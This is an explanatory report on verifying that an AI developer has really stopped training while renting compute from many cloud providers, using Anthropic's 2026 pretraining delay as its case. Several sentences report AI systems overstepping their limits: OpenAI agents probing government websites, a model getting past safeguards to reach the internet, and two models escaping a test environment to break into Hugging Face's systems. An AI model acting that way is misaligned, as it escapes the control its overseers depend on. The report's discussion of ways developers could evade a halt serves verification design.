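# Verifying that one AI developer has stopped training when its computing is rented from several cloud providers

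## One developer stops training: the parties and the computing involved

A training halt is a stated period in which a named AI developer runs no training of a defined kind or size. A developer can declare one, and a government with the right powers could order one. People outside the company will want to know whether the halt is real, but this is difficult to establish because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their work on computers rented from several cloud providers at once. Each provider has records only of its own machines, which keep answering customers' requests throughout the halt.

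### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic declared a halt of this kind on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for a federal law on frontier AI and lists steps the company had already taken towards them. One step was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gives two main reasons in the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to steal) and better alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). He adds that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted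 the decision.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that more than 100 employees were moving from model-building teams to safety and security work, after dozens had moved in earlier months. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

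The timing would make the delay hard to verify. Amodei announced it at the end of November, when part of the period had already passed, so no outsider knew at the start that there was anything to watch. The delay also concerned a run that had not begun. A verifier (the regulator, auditor or other outside body that judges whether the developer is keeping the halt) would have had to confirm that the run had not started anywhere, instead of observing a run stop.

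The halt was also narrow. In a footnote that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale internal research and expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), which Lifland wrote for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

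Press coverage in the first days relied on Anthropic's own account of the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, is based on the essay and cites no cloud provider, auditor or regulator confirming that the run had not started. The story also mentions METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff. A few weeks before the essay, it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That study doesn't show whether a particular run took place, but it is evidence that Anthropic will open its records to a reviewer when it chooses to. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, have also begun work at the company.

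Under the LessWrong post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was for show. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In reply, one commenter expected a whistleblower to expose a fake, and another thought Amodei would not throw away the company's reputation for a very minor gain. Anthropic had also been on the stock market for only eleven days, and its shares closed 15.9% up on the day of the essay, so a false statement would have put it at risk with its new shareholders as well. These are decent reasons to think that Amodei was telling the truth, but they don't address Archimedes' worry, because in that scenario the announcement is true and the company still gives up very little.

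OpenAI had halted training earlier in the year. In September it paused work on its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which left the company to judge both the stop and the restart.

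### Training, serving and the clusters that run both

A language model is a very large set of weights together with the software that uses them. In pretraining, the software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, and a large run takes weeks or months.

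Post-training covers all later training of an existing model. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues much the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests, which does not change its weights.

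Training a model and serving it to users involve largely the same arithmetic, so a chip that can do one can generally do the other. As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOPs) to process one token when serving and about 6*N* to train on one. Training needs more because it also involves working out corrections to the weights, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward calculation. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, *N* counts just those.

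The chips are accelerators, which are built for AI calculations. Examples include Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium. They sit in clusters, which are large groups of accelerators connected by a fast internal network. A big pretraining job uses thousands of them, often tens of thousands, as if they were one machine. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text, then all the groups combine their corrections to the model over the network before any group starts the next step. Because the groups wait for each other at every step, a single failed chip can hold up the rest. At intervals the job saves a full copy of the model to storage, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work.

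Serving instead divides a cluster among many copies of the model, each running on its own small group of chips. Each copy answers requests with little need to communicate with the others. The load rises and falls with users' daily activity. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because much of its computing goes into generating attempts, and a chip does the same work to generate an attempt as to answer a customer.

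A developer that stops pretraining has many other uses for its chips. Customers still want the current models, and the developer has usually promised to pay for the capacity whether it uses it or not. Spare chips can give faster answers, longer answers or room for more users. They can also serve the developer's own staff. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A chip that runs a finished model for an Anthropic engineer is serving by any technical definition, but it may well also be helping to build the next model. Even the highly restricted clusters that Anthropic is setting up for sensitive models are for both inference and training, according to Slashdot's excerpt.

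### Who can see what

The developer knows the most of the four parties to a halt. Its engineers wrote the code, chose the data and launched the jobs, so they know which jobs change a model's weights and what each one is for. The developer is also the party most likely to have something to hide.

A cloud provider owns or operates clusters and rents them out. It knows which accounts hold which chips and since when, how much power the racks draw, and how much traffic passes between the machines or in and out of the building. It does not normally read the customer's code, data or weights, because customers insist on this privacy and often encrypt what they store. A customer that rents whole machines may also run all the software on them itself. A provider might therefore be able to tell a verifier that 20,000 chips ran near full power for nine days with heavy traffic among them. The verifier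 would have to infer from these measurements whether that was a forbidden training run, and the developer may have another explanation. A provider also cannot see what the same customer is doing at other providers' sites.

The verifier starts with no information of its own and has only what the law lets it demand and what the developer and cloud providers volunteer. Its advantage is that it can compare measurements from every provider with the developer's account of its own jobs, which neither side would willingly do for the other.

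The public, here meaning customers, investors, rival developers and foreign governments, sees announcements and product releases. Models are released months after pretraining, so the absence of a new model in January doesn't show whether a run took place in December. Unless there is a leak, the public has to rely on the verifier, whose competence matters most to rivals deciding whether to slow down themselves.

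### Why this differs from a general shutdown

If every developer had to stop all computing, a verifier could check whether data centres were idle. An idle data centre draws far less power than a busy one, so an electricity meter or a thermal image would reveal a site that was still running. This check doesn't work when only one developer has to stop training, because its own chips stay on to serve customers and other companies' jobs run in the same buildings.

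An invented developer rents 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the amount of any accelerator that does the work of one Nvidia H100. Provider A supplies 450,000 of them, B 300,000, C 150,000 and D 100,000. The developer announces a halt of six weeks, or 1,008 hours, so the verifier has about 1.008 billion chip-hours to account for. The day before the halt, 300,000 of the chips were pretraining a model, and the developer moves them all to serving. The number of chips in use stays the same and the power draw at the four providers may hardly change, so an honest halt and a sham one can look much the same from outside the data centres.

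A verifier with perfect records from providers A, B and C but none from D could miss an entire frontier-scale training run. D has only a tenth of the chips, but if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 40% of an H100's peak at the precision common in training, they deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. That is about fifteen times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

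Renting makes it harder to establish which computing the developer is using. A developer that owned all its data centres would have a fixed list of buildings, and new ones take a long time to build. A tenant can add capacity within days if a provider has it free, perhaps through a subsidiary or reseller whose name the verifier wouldn't recognise. However, renting also gives the verifier another source of evidence, because the provider is a separate company with its own meters and billing records, which it kept for its own reasons before anyone considered a halt. The provider may be reluctant to embarrass a very large customer, but a developer that wanted to falsify those records would need the provider's help or a way into its systems.

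### The 2026 argument over pausing

For much of 2026, developers said they objected to a halt because one company stopping alone achieves little. In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

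By June Anthropic wanted AI developers to have a way to stop together. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes an Anthropic cofounder, who argued that everyone would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. The company feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It conceded that a pause by a single company would be easier to enact but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The Next Web reported that a useful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree, along with rules for what starts and ends it and who oversees it. Developers would also need a way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, and none existed.

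The Pacing the Frontier statement followed on July 28, about a week into the alarm over an OpenAI test in which two models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, backed by a third party, rather than a pause now.

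In his November essay, Amodei still considers "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He wants the field to go more slowly, and he wants a government able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, followed by a hard push for an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. They disagree largely about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low needs many years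 of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, while Amodei writes as though good choices at home could achieve most of the necessary safety.

Both positions depend on halts that outsiders can check. A government that blocks one company's training run has to know whether the company obeyed, and a pause meant as a signal to Beijing will have little effect if Beijing's only evidence is a blog post. The verifier's task would differ, though. To confirm that a run has been blocked, the verifier must establish that one very large computing job does not exist. Lifland's group favours caps on the computing used for AI research. Under a cap, the verifier would have to count the small experiments that Anthropic kept running during its delay, and arguably the hours that Claude spends writing Anthropic's code.

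## Writing a halt that cloud records can confirm

Anthropic's delay covered only the pretraining of its next model. No cloud provider could have confirmed such a halt, because a provider's records don't identify the model that a job is for. A halt is easier to check if its terms are based on what providers already record, such as chip counts, hours and locations.

### Four versions of the promise

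If the developer had to switch off every chip it rents, providers could easily confirm this from their meters, or do it themselves by suspending the accounts. They still couldn't rule out chips that the developer rents elsewhere or under another name. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, treats complete shutdown as a last resort that stays reliable when subtler monitoring leaves doubt. It would also be ruinously expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the invented developer would owe its four providers about $2 billion for 1.008 billion idle chip-hours and have nothing to sell in the meantime. A developer seems unlikely to volunteer for this, and a government seems unlikely to order it except in an emergency.

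A ban on pretraining above a stated number of FLOP costs far less. The developer can still use the chips it rents, because the 300,000 that were pretraining move to serving, and the main loss is a six-week delay to the next model. Each provider could report whether the developer held a large block of connected chips that worked in sync for weeks, but not whether the job was pretraining. A long reinforcement learning run on an existing model might use just as many chips, and telling the two apart would require the developer's code and data. The drafters would do better to ban any training job above the threshold, not only pretraining.

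A ban on all training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, avoids that argument but creates worse problems. A fine-tuning job can finish in an afternoon on eight chips, and no provider can confirm what every group of eight chips in a fleet of a million is doing. The ban could also make existing models less safe. When users find a way to make a model help with an attack, developers often fix it with more training. Under the ban, the developer would have to rely on filters until the halt ended.

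The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines almost the same halt by what the developer must do. The developer must use its computing only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This wording is better for a verifier because a provider can recognise an idle chip. The developer gives up its research and its own staff's use of the models but keeps its revenue.

A cap on the share of computing used for research is the most flexible version. The same proposal suggests reserving at least, for example, 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the developer publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. For the invented developer, 5% is 50,000 chips, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, so even a tight cap can allow a fairly large training run. How much the developer loses depends on the percentage.

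Providers can supply the total number of chip-hours for this calculation but little information about the share used for research, because they measure only activity, not its purpose. Counting outside customers' requests wouldn't fix this, because a developer could have its externally deployed models do research and then secretly bring the results back into the company, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measurements the company shares about itself, but those figures come from the developer rather than its cloud providers.

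Anthropic has adopted another rule with the same weakness. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), the company will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next generation. A cloud provider can't confirm this wait because it can't tell which model is running on a customer's chips or what the model's output is used for.

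### Where to set the threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international verification, four of which set limits on training. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets the lowest limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²², with a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training.

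The table converts the bans into chips, assuming as before that each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach it in six weeks | Share of the invented developer's chips | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 689,000 | 69% | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁵ | 6,890 | 0.7% | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | 689 | 0.07% | 2.9 days |
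| 10²³ (post-training) | 69 | 0.007% | 7 hours |

The highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would restrict little over six weeks. If the 300,000 chips had continued pretraining, they would have added about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the limit. A limit that high is useful only if it counts all the computation used on a model since its training began, which requires the verifier to have records from before the halt. Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, also propose speed limits, of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. A provider can check these more easily because they depend on how many chips work together at one moment, not on a job's history.

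Low limits cause the opposite problem. Even if the verifier could explain 99% of the developer's chip-hours, which would be impressive across four companies, the other 1% could still deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for fourteen runs at the 10²⁴ limit. To exclude even one such run, the verifier would have to explain all but 0.07% of the chip-hours. Short runs are also hard to spot. A job that takes 10,000 chips less than three days would hardly show in a weekly average, and a post-training job at the 10²³ limit could finish within several hours.

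Koopmanschap and Barten think the main difficulty with a lower limit is finding unknown facilities. Checking known chips gets more expensive as the limit falls but, in their view, not fundamentally harder, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. But a site of 1,000 has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

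They are confident about known chips because they assume a regime with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices. Ordinary cloud contracts provide none of these, so a low limit makes both parts of the job harder for a rented fleet. The developer can also rent 689 chips through a reseller, in a building everyone already knows about, so it doesn't need a container.

There are still good reasons to want a low limit. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given number of operations can achieve. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But their proposal is for a worldwide ban that might last for decades, while a six-week halt by one developer only aims to keep it from starting to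 train its next frontier model. Frontier runs now take well over 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁵ is comfortably below them, and providers might be able to confirm it.

### Activities on the border

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because most of it can look like serving. As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* parameters takes 2*N* operations to generate a token and 6*N* to train on it. If the software keeps one attempt in ten for training, it spends 20*N* on generation for every 6*N* on training, so about 77% of the arithmetic is the same as for answering customers. The developer could do that part during the halt without changing any weights, store the graded attempts, and update the weights afterwards. The AI Futures Project counts this stockpiling of data among the biggest pitfalls of an all-serving halt.

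Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, allows the same trick. So does distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Suppose a model that uses 500 billion weights per token generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 20 billion weights then trains on them. Generating the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training on it takes 1.2 × 10²³, so a limit that counts only training misses nearly nine-tenths of the computation.

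The developer could also pay another company to generate the data. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they retain from serving their models. These promises are sensible, but they concern what happens to files after they leave the chips, which a cloud provider doesn't see. A halt should cover generating training data as well as training, but checking this part will depend on the developer's own records.

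The halt needs to limit total computation as well as the computation in each job, because small experiments add up. A 10²² FLOP experiment keeps 1,000 chips busy for about seven hours, and a thousand of them total 10²⁵ FLOP without any single job coming near the per-job limit. By the end, the developer would know a good deal more about how to train its next model.

Safety research has the best claim to an exemption, since a halt meant to protect safety shouldn't stop it. But a provider can't distinguish fine-tuning for safety from any other fine-tuning. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw the line either, since most research probably mixes safety and capabilities. It would require developers to publish the code and results of exempt work, so that a company using the exemption for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.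 The group concedes that this could make the safety work less relevant, because companies would keep their production code out of it. It would start with a requirement of about 5% of computing and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

For a six-week halt, a simpler remedy is to put all permitted training, whatever its purpose, on one small cluster. The developer can then decide for itself which projects run there, and the cluster's size limits the harm a dishonest choice could do.

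### Software progress during the halt

During a halt on large runs, researchers can still find better ways of training. Lifland objects that these improvements would pile up unused, in what he calls a "software overhang". Capabilities could then jump suddenly when runs resume, and in the meantime China could steal the unused methods or they could spread to other developers. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, with larger runs and more data making up the rest. If that's right, a halt on runs alone would not stop the larger source of progress.

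Suppose, as an invented example, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Over a six-week halt, they would cut it by a factor of about 1.13, so a run that would have taken 100 days would take 88, and the developer would recover 12 of the 42 days it lost. Over a year-long halt, the run would shrink from 100 days to 33. The true rate of improvement may well be higher, because AI is speeding up the research.

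Lifland's group nevertheless supports at least one narrow limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. The limit might also last, or regulators might lift it gradually. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some overhang. For example, a company that moves computing from research to serving can move it back. They also hope that a flawed standard would give developers and regulators something to amend.

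This seems right for a short halt. Rivals also have more reason to match a modest halt they can check than an ambitious one they must take on trust. The danger is that governments settle for the narrow version because it is easier to verify, then keep renewing it while the software improves.

With narrow wording, the verifier must still search for hidden computing. Lifland argues that even a rule about training runs requires an inventory of all the developer's computing, because the obvious way to cheat is to use chips that nobody is monitoring.

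### Limits on loss

Another approach is to limit how good a model gets in pretraining, instead of how much computing goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 for perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. OpenAI works with its logarithm, the pretraining loss, which for a text of *T* tokens is

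*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rises from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone.

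A limit based on loss accounts for improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP limit misses. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a post that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The employee considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering their training set-up or the test format, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Three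 successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same exchange that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which would again create an overhang.

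Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would suit AI less well as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. His suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits now looks wrong, given how fast OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, but his warning about the laws still holds. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that, on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more capable.

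Larsen and colleagues show how a company might cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but to catch subtler versions they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Cloud providers hold none of this evidence. Measuring the loss requires the model's weights and the test text, and OpenAI's test text is its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Providers can't infer the loss from the number of chips either, because a better training method reaches a lower loss on the same chips. A run's loss also starts above any limit and falls below it partway through, with no change in the chips, power or network traffic at that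 moment. The capability thresholds that Amodei favours have the same problem. Limits of this kind might work with evaluators inside the company, but cloud providers couldn't confirm that a developer had kept to them.

### A model halt clause

The clause below, written for the invented developer, confines all training to 5,000 chips at provider A, so everything else the developer rents should be serving models or idle. At the usual rate, a job using all 5,000 chips for six weeks would reach only about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause also keeps a threshold because an unusually efficient job, or one using less precise arithmetic, could pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

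The cluster leaves ample room for repairs. For a model that uses 500 billion weights per token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 25 minutes. Most other research stops, so the developer gives up much more than it would under Anthropic's promise. The verifier decides whether to extend the halt, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether to extend its delay.

> 1. *Activity.* During the halt, the Developer shall not run any job that changes the weights of an AI model, except under paragraph 5. It shall not generate or buy model outputs for use in training after the halt.
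>
> 2. *Threshold.* Training under paragraph 5 shall not take any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, counted from the start of that model's training and including the generation of its training data. For models that the Developer released before the halt, only operations during the halt count. Jobs that exchange weights or weight updates count as one job.
>
> 3. *Entities.* The halt binds the Developer, every company it controls, and anyone who trains a model on its behalf or from its weights. It applies to all chips that they own, rent or borrow, from any provider or reseller.
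>
> 4. *Start.* The halt starts at 00:00 UTC on 4 January 2027. By then the Developer shall have stopped every training job outside the cluster in paragraph 5 and given the Verifier a list of those jobs and the chips each one used.
>
> 5. *Exemptions.* The Developer may serve its customers and its own staff any model that it finished training before the start. It may train models for any purpose, including safety research, on one cluster of at most 5,000 H100-equivalents at Provider A. Provider A shall separate this cluster from the Developer's other chips and log all transfers in and out.
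>
> 6. *End.* The halt ends at 00:00 UTC on 15 February 2027 if the Verifier has confirmed in writing that it has complete records from every provider and has found no breach. Otherwise it continues until the Verifier confirms this or until 29 March 2027, whichever comes first.

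## Listing every cluster the developer can use

The halt clause covers every chip that the developer owns, rents or borrows. The verifier needs a full list of these chips before reading any logs, since records from four providers don't show what the developer is running at a fifth. Even a small unlisted cluster could matter, because the 6,890 H100-equivalents that can reach the clause's limit in six weeks draw only about 7 megawatts. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an essay on The Information's reporting, puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, so a cluster of that size would be about 0.14% of that capacity.

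### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic is a good test case because it had to describe its contracts to sell shares. It submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for a US share offering, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26 and amended it in November. By November 10, it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

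Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, only about 31% of the total at the time, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the prospectus that SpaceX comes next, with up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips. That contract was worth nearly $45 billion when SpaceX disclosed it in May, according to *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (Bloomberg, 2026), so a list made in May would have been badly out of date by October.

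Anthropic has also signed deals with newer clouds. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a six-year deal with Nscale for 460 megawatts. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* covers a contract that followed days later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a deal with CoreWeave reported at $6.8 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, Anthropic signed with Volta in August, about a week after Volta launched, so a verifier working from a list of known AI clouds would not have thought to ask Volta.

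Anthropic is also setting up its own sites, under the name Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first site opened this year and that Fluidstack is one of the operators. These sites may be harder to check than an ordinary cloud, because the operator works for the developer and might keep only the records the developer asks for.

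Anthropic uses four families of chips, and its own software assigns each job to particular chips at a particular cloud, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software saves money and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It could also make it fairly easy to move a job to a new provider, if that provider has chips of a kind Anthropic already uses.

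The table separates what Anthropic has contracted from what suppliers have delivered. Some of the capacities and conditions come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), and *meet the father of claude*, a page by the investor InterCapital.

| Supplier | Chips | Contracted | Delivered by late 2026 | Term and exit rights | Source |
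|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | At least $121.3bn; about 3.5 GW through Broadcom from 2027 | Part | To July 2033; Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach | Sean, Zinner; gigawatts from InterCapital |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0bn; up to 5 GW | Part | To April 2036; only after a serious breach | Sean, Zinner; gigawatts from InterCapital |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9bn; up to 1 GW | Term began in November 2026 | To June 2033; only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity | Sean; gigawatts from SiliconANGLE |
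| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5bn | Part, with the rest due in December 2026 | Into 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period | Zinner |
| Nscale | Unclear | About $45bn; 460 MW | None; site due at the end of 2027 | Six years; Nscale still has to raise finance | Kobie, Augment, Cape Fear Advisors |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $35bn | Unclear | Nearly all of it ends if Lambda can't secure its building | Augment, Cape Fear Advisors |
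| Volta | Unclear | $10bn | Unclear | Six years | Stanciuc |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia | $6.8bn | Unclear | Several years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| AMD | MI450 | Up to 2 GW | None; due from the first half of 2027 | Depends on price and financing | SiliconANGLE, Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic Direct | Leased, partly through Broadcom | $125.2bn of rent | First site open | Five years for the chips, up to 20 for some power and buildings | Forlini, Global Data Center Hub |

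The dollar figures for the three large clouds, SpaceX and Anthropic Direct trace back to Anthropic's filing, where a false statement would be serious. Most of the others come from press reports or announcements, which can be very inaccurate. An earlier report put the Google contract at $200 billion over five years, but the October filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner couldn't tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

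Adding up the rows could also count the same capacity twice, because AMD's chips have to be installed in a building that Anthropic may already rent under another contract.

Much of the capacity Anthropic has contracted doesn't exist yet. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted the deals, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports from the same count that they add up to 14.8 gigawatts, on top of the 1 or 2 gigawatts Anthropic had reserved earlier. If about 5 gigawatts were running in 2026, that is less than a third of the total. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the money committed by early November was for arrangements that somebody could still cancel or that depended on a supplier finding finance, premises or permits. The verifier has to check the logs of the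 chips that have arrived, but also needs the list of contracts to know where the next ones will be installed.

### OpenAI's suppliers

The terms below come from announcements and filings by OpenAI and its suppliers up to February 2026. Later deals may have changed them, and the announcements contain little detail on how either side can end a deal.

| Supplier | Contracted | Chips | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
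| Microsoft | $250bn of additional cloud services (October 2025) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Oracle | Up to 4.5 GW, over $300bn (2025) | Not specified | About five years |
| Amazon | $38bn (November 2025), then $100bn more (February 2026) | Nvidia, then about 2 GW of Trainium | Seven years, then eight |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn (by September 2025) | Nvidia | First contract to October 2030 |
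| Cerebras | 750 MW (January 2026) | Cerebras | Delivered in stages through 2028 |

Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so it would have heard about any large new supplier. Microsoft gave up that right in the same agreement that committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of its cloud services, and no other company now has a reason to know all of OpenAI's suppliers.

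### Paying for chips and using them

A verifier may not be able to tell from the developer's cloud bills whether it has stopped training, because the bills may not change at all even if it stops a run on 300,000 chips.

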